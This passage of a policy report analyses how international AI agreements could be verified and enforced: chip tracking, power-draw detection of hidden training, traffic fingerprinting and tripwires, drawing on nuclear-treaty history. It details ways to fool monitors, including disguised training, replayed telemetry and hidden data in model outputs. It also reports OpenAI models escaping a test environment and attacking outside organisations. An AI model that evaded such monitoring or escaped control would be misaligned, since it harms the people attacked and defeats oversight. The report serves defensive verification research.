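A site of that size could still train a large model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

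Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the computing needed for dangerous models falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips at sites of any size and can follow new ones from the factory. If they track new chips well, they need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach such sites afterwards. This judgement is about technical feasibility and leaves out the legal and political obstacles to giving inspectors so much access.

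### Accounting for the chips' time

At a known data centre, inspectors can account for chip time much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The owner logs every job. Inspectors choose some jobs, rerun parts of them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. They then work out whether the unconfirmed chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so this data centre would need about 16 years to complete one using only its unexplained chip-hours. But 100 such data centres pooling their unexplained chip-hours could finish it in about two months.

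The trusted computers would have to handle commercial and military secrets without leaking them, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, large groups of chips constantly exchange data. Running a finished model for users (inference) requires much less communication beyond the group of chips running it. Inspectors could therefore allow groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links out of it. These groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the owner's programs. The limit would become less useful if developers found ways to train with less communication.

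### Recognising training from electricity

Power readings could reveal training without exposing the owner's data. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the numbers in the model, which it doesn't do during inference, and this update changes the current the chip draws.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings across 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. When tested on models they had not used to build it, their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

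Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. To test the software on each disguise, they prepared it with examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which mixed small training updates with ordinary inference. Adding a rule for detecting the brief drop in current during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. These results are encouraging, but the extra rule was designed for a disguise the researchers already knew about, and a government might invent a better disguise.

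Chips also measure their own power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings, taken once a second from nine types of chip, to look for hidden training. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, this method averaged about 98% accuracy across 20 ways of disguising training but caught only 43% of training under the hardest one. A more basic weakness is that the owner's software supplies the readings, so a cheating owner could replay readings from innocent work.

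In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that does not need examples of cheating. Inspectors record the current while the chip does only declared work, then flag anything that later looks different. With a small model on one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference. The method detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, though 47 began while an earlier alarm was still on.

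The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had its own sensor and the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or respond only to alarms that lasted longer. The true rate is also uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the test and ran inference for less than half an hour. For inference alone, the data are consistent with anything from zero to about six false alarms an hour.

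An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. Non-AI programs set it off almost continuously. The monitor depends on good recordings of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, they will usually notice, because that work keeps setting off alarms. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recordings, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work.

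A single meter for the whole site would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated power data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

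A day contains 288 five-minute observations, so a 1% false-alarm rate would cause about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and his co-authors therefore also tested each day's readings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the day-long test caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more computing to get the same result. Detection might be less accurate at real sites than in the simulation, and any equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

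All these methods are faster than an agreement would require. In Gan's model of a pause, a state had about 6 to 12 months to respond to a breakout, while these monitors take between a few seconds and a day. Finding chips that have no monitor is likely to take much longer.

### How much hidden work a meter can rule out

It is harder to tell from power use how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold. The main cause was the number format, because calculations with less precise numbers use less energy, but the values being multiplied also mattered. An owner could choose values that reduce the energy needed for the declared work and use the energy saved for hidden work.

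Suppose the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, and inspectors know its number format. Given the measured energy use per operation, the power reading is consistent with hidden work of up to about 2.14*h* + 0.26, where 1 is everything the chip could do in the declared format. The hidden work must also fit into the chip's free time, which limits it to 2(1 − *h*) if it uses a simpler format that runs twice as fast. The smaller limit applies, and it is highest when *h* is 0.42. In that worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format.

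That figure assumes that every condition favours the cheat. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41% of capacity. If inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the agreement adds other restrictions, the upper limit falls to 5.9%. For a stock of a million chips, that is still the capacity of 59,000.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

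A cheat who trains a secret model may also need to get it out of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway for all traffic into and out of the data centre. It would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the data and send inspectors only the hash. The hash would not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the owner later changed the data.

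Inspectors could then choose records at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the work and check that it produced the same output. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can check that it contains only hashes. The gateway also rewrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, because a cheat could otherwise hide messages in their contents or timing.

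The design still needs testing with real equipment. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They cite other systems that process traffic at such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The largest known gap is in the AI model's answers, where small variations could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of a word). A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close much of the gap. The gateway would not stop secret training inside the site, and a hidden cable or radio link would bypass it.

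### Staff, interviews and resident inspectors

A large AI project needs many people, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues propose programmes in which employees report violations privately, without publishing commercial or military secrets. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If only 20 know, it is 18%. A government would choose people it expected to stay silent, so the real chances could be lower.

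Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Watching for such recruitment would help less if AI systems took over much of the research.

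National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission. But their evidence is harder to use in an agreement, because outsiders may not be able to check it and the agencies may not want to reveal their sources.

Barnett also briefly suggests placing resident inspectors in AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. These inspectors could follow test results and safety incidents as they happened, instead of waiting for the company's reports. But an inspector who reported only to the host government would do little to reassure a rival. The rival would want its own inspector, or one that both governments trusted, and the host would worry about spying. Either kind of inspector could easily miss a secret project elsewhere.

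### Which methods are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that the ones most needed for treaties are the least developed. The table combines some of Ansari's ratings with estimates from the other proposals.

| Method | Readiness | Assessment by |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Could begin immediately if states gave access | Scher and Thiergart |
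| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready, but cover only each company's own customers | Ansari |
| Estimating a site's computing from its power use | Ready for rough estimates | Ansari |
| Recognising training when the owner cooperates | Ready | Ansari |
| Recognising training that the owner tries to hide | Needs more engineering | Ansari |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
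| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Ansari |

H100 chips already have counters that record how many operations they perform, but engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and a chip's owner could interfere with them. Developing new meters and bringing them into wide use would take about five and a half to eight years. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no design is likely to resist a determined government completely.

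In April 2026 Ansari also noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since published the rates described above, but these come only from simulations and tests on single chips.

If the more advanced methods fail, states could turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort at known sites. But with a shutdown, states would also lose the chips' ordinary benefits, so better monitoring is valuable mainly because it lets permitted work continue.

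### How AI chips differ from bomb material

AI chips are in some ways as easy to watch as uranium or plutonium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large groups of them use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can also count chips individually, which they can't do with uranium gas in a pipe.

AI chips are harder to restrict than weapon-grade uranium, which governments can ban from most places without disrupting ordinary life. Businesses, hospitals and universities use AI chips for legitimate work, and the same chips can often do work that an agreement would forbid. Millions of them were in use before any agreement existed. Trained models can also be copied like any other file, whereas enriching uranium for a second bomb takes about as much work as for the first. The largest publicly available models take up about one terabyte, and running one takes only a few chips.

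The number of chips that inspectors need to find also falls as software improves. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips today might need 3,300 next year at the slower rate, or fewer than 170 at the faster one. Either number would fit in a site below the satellite limit. By contrast, better software will not reduce the uranium-235 needed for a bomb from 25 kg to 25 grams.

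### Could the option to restrain AI disappear?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. He wants them to remain able to ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make these limits useless.

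Barnett lists 15 developments that could make the plan harder or impossible, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are more efficient training and new methods that need far less computing. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help. In his view, another six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that nobody tracks, and four would be reversible, such as governments' refusal to allow inspections.

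The argument is strongest on copying. Developers normally make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett says nobody has found a way to prove every copy is gone. After someone trained a dangerous model, inspectors would need to monitor every group of chips that could run it, including very small ones. Preventing the training would be much easier.

How soon the plan stops working depends heavily on the rate of progress. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. If that number fell threefold each year, it would reach 100 in a little over six years. If it fell 60-fold each year, it would get there in less than two. The slower rate might leave just enough time to develop in-chip meters and get them into wide use, but the faster one would not. Both rates describe progress without international limits on research. An agreement that restricted research could slow progress, though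 Barnett acknowledges that such restrictions would be hard to verify.

The plan also allows people to keep using existing models, because Barnett assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. His definition includes models that could substantially help to develop dangerous ones. If an existing model meets that definition, the plan would have to include monitoring of inference, which is more difficult, from the start.

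Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. For the same reason, we may already have passed it. He thinks his first steps would impose a relatively small burden. Chip makers and their smaller customers might disagree, because the steps include limits on direct sales to small buyers and location tracking that owners can't turn off.

If governments believe that monitoring will soon stop working, conflict could also become more likely. A government that expects inspections to become useless in two years has a reason to negotiate now, but also a reason to attack a rival's data centres while it can still find them.

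## Tripwires: deciding in advance what counts as a violation

A power meter may show that 10,000 chips are training a model, but it can't show whether the agreement allows it. The parties have to settle that beforehand, because a government that already has the evidence will be tempted to define the violation to suit itself. A good tripwire passes four tests:

- The other side can observe that someone has crossed it.
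- A violator crosses it before the danger arrives, while a response can still work.
- A complying party is unlikely to cross it by accident, and a cheat can't gain most of the advantage by creeping up to it.
- The parties have named someone to judge whether a crossing has happened.

An AI agreement could attach tripwires to the computing that goes into a model, to what the model can do, to incidents, or to acts against the inspection regime.

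| Tripwire | Can a rival observe it? | Does it come before the danger? | Accidents and creeping | Who could judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a set number | Yes, at monitored sites | Yes, if the number is low enough | Few accidents, but easy to stop just below | Inspectors with records of chip use |
| A measured capability | Only with access to the model | Often not, because the model already exists | A developer may cross it unknowingly | Expert testers, who may disagree |
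| An incident | Often, if it harms outsiders | No | Many are accidents | Investigators, after some delay |
| Expelling inspectors or cutting cameras | Yes, almost at once | Usually | Equipment fails, and access can shrink gradually | The inspectors themselves |

### Limits on computing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for training compute. States would prohibit training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between that and a "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site.

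These thresholds reinforce each other. At the H100 speed assumed in the last section, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. Anyone who wanted to break the ban secretly would first have to gather more chips, which is itself a violation. A developer working openly would come under monitoring long before reaching the banned level.

Developers decide before a training run begins how much computing it will use, so they are unlikely to exceed a limit by mistake. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer a computing limit to capability tests as the trigger for a pause, because computing is easier to measure objectively and a limit allows action before a dangerous model exists. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

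It is less clear where the line should be. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a possible first ceiling, ten times the threshold for the ban Scher and colleagues propose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, but they chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Some existing models were already above their threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

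A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run just below 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well.

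Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a new model reaches a known level of performance with less computing. They point out that the European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. Two rival states have no such authority above them. Both would have to agree to lower the limit, and one of them might be planning a training run just below the old one.

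A rival could check these limits at monitored sites with the methods in the last section. Hidden sites are harder to check. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began.

### Capabilities that companies measure

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines its tripwires by what a model can do. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, has a level called "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach this level in either of two ways:

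- With no human help, it can discover and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached its Critical level. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had done so, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had. Astra got a perfect score on one test of writing exploits, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also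 broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

This is substantial evidence of a dangerous capability, but the definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", so two honest judges could disagree about whether a model meets it. A rival state would find it even harder to judge. It could test the released model, but OpenAI trained Astra to refuse prohibited cyber requests, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. A rival may therefore discover a capability only after the developer has begun using it.

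Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress would also meet the threshold, meaning that the company would "observe or expect double the rate of progress" it would expect without significant help from AI, and that automation could plausibly explain much of the increase.

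Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without its own help, so even Anthropic has to estimate that baseline.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, a judgement "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A document dated the day before had concluded that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers expected progress.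 But a rival could not check either from outside, and might believe whichever it found more alarming.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed setting thresholds in advance for automated AI research. Under the proposal, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop guidelines that include "thresholds for unacceptable risk from an AI system when undertaking automated AI R&D". The guidelines would also include "if-then" commitments, so that a model reaching a set level of capability or risk "triggers a mitigation or release decision".

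IFP gives illustrative examples, such as a model that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, but does not propose actual thresholds. Companies would not have to commit to the guidelines. Crossing a threshold would only be a reason to consider moving researchers and chips from the riskiest work to safety research and wider use of existing AI. A rival therefore has nothing to check yet. IFP does recommend that the United States and China develop guidelines together, which could at least give them common definitions.

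Outside judges would make company thresholds more credible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with regulators able to block training or release. This would reduce a company's power to judge itself, but a foreign rival would still have to trust the regulator. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, so no third member could settle the dispute if each accused the other of a violation.

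### Incidents

An incident can be easier to recognise than a capability, because outsiders may be among the victims. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agreement could require a response to any such escape, but the response would come after the harm had begun.

Developers may also know about incidents that outsiders cannot see. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two bills in the US Congress that would require developers to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and require them to disclose whether internal use of a model was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can "materially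 accelerate or automate" AI research. A rival government would still depend on what American officials chose to share from these reports.

An incident is also weak evidence of intent. If an escaped model attacks another country's computers, that country may not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate. A tripwire for incidents is therefore better suited to starting a joint investigation than to showing that a government has cheated.

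### Acts against the inspectors

If a government expels inspectors or cuts their cameras, the inspectors know almost at once, without having to work out what is happening inside. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost four years later. Other governments had an early and clear warning but did not respond in a way that prevented the bomb.

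An AI agreement could count it as a violation to disconnect a power sensor, move chips out of a camera's view or refuse to rerun a sample of declared work. Inspectors could confirm any of these without knowing what the owner was training, so the owner would not have to reveal commercial or military secrets.

A tripwire triggered by interference with monitoring can miss a state that cheats at a hidden site, since that state has no need to interfere with cameras elsewhere. Inspections can also stop for innocent reasons, as they did under New START during the pandemic. An agreement could allow a fixed time for repairing a camera, provided that inspectors could visit in the meantime.

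A government may also obstruct inspectors for reasons unrelated to the forbidden activity, as Saddam Hussein did to protect himself. American officials took his obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. The parties can avoid that mistake if they treat the loss of access itself as the violation and demand that access be restored.

Access can also shrink gradually. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras but let inspectors continue visiting its declared nuclear plants. Any agreement therefore needs to specify how much lost access counts as a violation.

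### How uranium creeps towards weapon-grade

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above. Enriching natural uranium to just below that threshold takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

The table shows how much work remains to produce weapon-grade uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures are based on waste containing 0.3% uranium-235 and a plant that supplies 5,000 separative work units a year, about the capacity Iran kept under the 2015 deal. They exclude the time needed to rearrange the equipment.

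| Starting material | Share of work already done | Units of work left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0% | 5,360 | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 64% | 1,920 | 4.6 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 90% | 510 | 5 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 98% | 130 | 9 days |

The early stages of enrichment take the most work because the plant has to process so much material. Each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium requires about 218 kg of natural uranium, but only 4.6 kg of uranium already enriched to 20%.

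A state could therefore enrich uranium to 19.75%, still describe it as low-enriched, and have done about nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to bomb material. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of low-enriched uranium within a year, but the plant in this example could turn a large enough stock into bomb material in about five weeks.

Uranium at the 2015 deal's 3.67% limit needed far more enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran would have needed about 740 kg of it for one bomb, but the deal let Iran keep only about 200 kg. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran openly crossed the enrichment limit in steps. It reached about 4.5% in July 2019, 20% in January 2021 and 60% in April 2021. It did not announce a move to 90%, but by June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

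### Sharp lines and vague lines

When a line is sharp, a rival knows exactly how far it can go. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned at the United Nations that Iran would cross a red line if it produced enough 20% enriched uranium to make a bomb after further enrichment. Analysts usually put that amount at about 240 kg of uranium gas.

Iran continued to produce uranium enriched to 20%, but converted some of it to an oxide that centrifuges can't process directly, and its stock of gas remained below 240 kg. The red line may have influenced the decision to convert it, though Iran also wanted the oxide for reactor fuel. Meanwhile, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, which reduced the time it would need to produce bomb material. A rival's compliance with a red line offers little safety if the rival can keep advancing in ways the line doesn't cover.

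A vague line makes it harder for a rival to stop just short of it. A cautious rival may stay well back because it does not know when the other side will respond, but a bolder one may take a small step to find out, then another if nothing happens. A state may also cross a vague line by mistake, and its rival may see deliberate defiance.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to draw a sharp line around a capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached one of its AI research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it replaced the pause trigger with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid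 slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive argued that it made little sense to bind one company while its competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic had to clarify its new policy within weeks. The policy's reference to doubling progress could mean either faster improvement in AI or more productive researchers, so in April Anthropic specified the former. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the fifth version that year. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too, as its models approached the existing limits. Such revisions may improve the rules, but a rival has little reason to rely on limits that the other side can change as it approaches them.

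Rivals will therefore probably do better with sharp lines for things inspectors can count or see, such as chips, training compute and loss of access. Capability tests can help them decide where to put those lines. Setting a line well before the danger leaves time to respond, but it also catches more harmless activity, which makes a violent response especially dangerous. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose requires developers to accept monitoring if they exceed a lower threshold, and bans training only at a hundred times that much compute.

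## Penalties that follow automatically and penalties that need a decision

After inspectors report that a state has crossed a tripwire, other governments still have to decide how to respond. The strategist Fred Iklé (1961) argued in *After Detection* that the risk of discovery does not deter a government by itself. The government must also fear that the victim's reaction will harm it more than the violation benefits it.

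Most treaties leave governments to decide how to respond after a violation. This lets them weigh the evidence and the circumstances, but it also gives the violator and its friends a chance to obstruct the decision.

### North Korea's false declaration

In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only in 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples did not fit this account. The plutonium and the waste came from different batches, and radioactive decay products pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea might therefore have had more plutonium than it declared, though the samples could not show how much.

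In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected undeclared waste. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. The agency's board reported the case to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China opposed sanctions and could have vetoed them.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. The United States had begun seeking sanctions, but in October 1994 it made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It could put off a full account of that production until much of the work on the new reactors was finished, and it never gave one.

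The freeze that came from bargaining kept the known plutonium plants idle for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after the first bomb test and more than 13 years after the board's first report.

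### The end of the INF Treaty

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. American officials later said they thought Russia had disguised the tests by flying the missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the longer flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself.

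The treaty's joint commission could discuss the dispute but could not rule on it. Inspection rights had ended in 2001, so American inspectors could not examine the missile. The NATO allies formally endorsed the accusation only in December 2018. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August, five years after the public accusation. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own.

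Withdrawal was a strange punishment because it freed Russia from the limit it was accused of breaking. Russia lost only American restraint, and the United States had no such missiles ready to deploy. The United States also had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the forbidden range. Gan's model of an AI pause relies on the same kind of penalty, since the victim can respond only by restarting its own programme.

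### How the snapback reversed the vote

The 2015 nuclear deal promised Iran relief from UN sanctions. Iran's opponents wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but a Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked any new sanctions.

The negotiators' answer became known as the snapback. Its terms are in Resolution 2231, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure ran as follows:

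1. A state taking part in the deal notified the Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one in the first ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.
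4. The accuser could stop the process before then by telling the Council that the issue had been resolved.

| | New sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the vote | Should sanctions begin? | Should relief continue? |
| Result if the resolution fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Who can settle the matter with a veto | A permanent member that opposes sanctions | A permanent member that wants sanctions |

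The snapback was automatic only after a government decided to start it, and the resolution did not require an IAEA finding first. A state acting on bad evidence or in bad faith could therefore have restored sanctions even if Iran was complying. The resolution encouraged the parties to use the deal's own dispute procedure and protected existing contracts from retroactive penalties, but it did not require the Council to establish the facts.

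The penalty also applied only to Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept within the main limits. If Iran had used the snapback to complain, it would have brought UN sanctions on itself. Its remaining option was to reduce its own compliance, which it began to do in 2019.

In August 2020 the United States tried to start the snapback. In a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), it claimed "a fixed right to initiate snapback", regardless of what it had done about the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members opposed the attempt, the Council's president took no action on it, and hardly any government treated the sanctions as restored. The resolution's drafters had removed the usual opportunity to block a penalty, but governments could still dispute whether the accuser was entitled to make the accusation,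 and the resolution did not say who should decide that.

### Six years of waiting, then thirty days

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) opposed the American attempt and did not start the procedure themselves until 2025. By then, according to an E3 letter (2025), Iran had been openly departing from its commitments for six years and held more than 40 times the enriched uranium that the deal allowed.

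The size of the penalty helps to explain the delay. Resolution 2231 recorded Iran's statement that it would stop performing its commitments if the Council restored the sanctions "in whole or in part". Enrichment slightly above the limit hardly justified ending the whole deal, and the snapback included no smaller penalty. Iran could therefore exceed the limits in steps, none of which clearly justified the full response.

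The E3 eventually had to decide because the snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. The process took 30 days, so they had to start it by mid-September or lose the option.

They did so on 28 August. In their notification, the E3 (2025) wrote that each country was "acting individually" as a participant in the deal, probably so that a challenge to one would not defeat the other two. They wanted Iran to use the next 30 days to resume talks with the United States, meet its obligations to the IAEA and deal with its stock of highly enriched uranium (UKPOL, *UK, France and Germany trigger UN ‘snapback’ over Iran*). On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but the E3 did not think this was enough.

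When the Council voted on continuing the relief on 19 September, Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). Russia and China had also proposed extending the deal's term until 18 April 2026 (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). A last attempt to extend the relief failed on 26 September with the same totals (United Nations, *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time the next day, according to the German Foreign Office.

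The outcome depended on the reversed vote. If those nine members had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution. Under the snapback, the supporters of relief needed nine votes and got four, so the Western members did not need their vetoes.

### Sanctions in force, with nobody to supervise them
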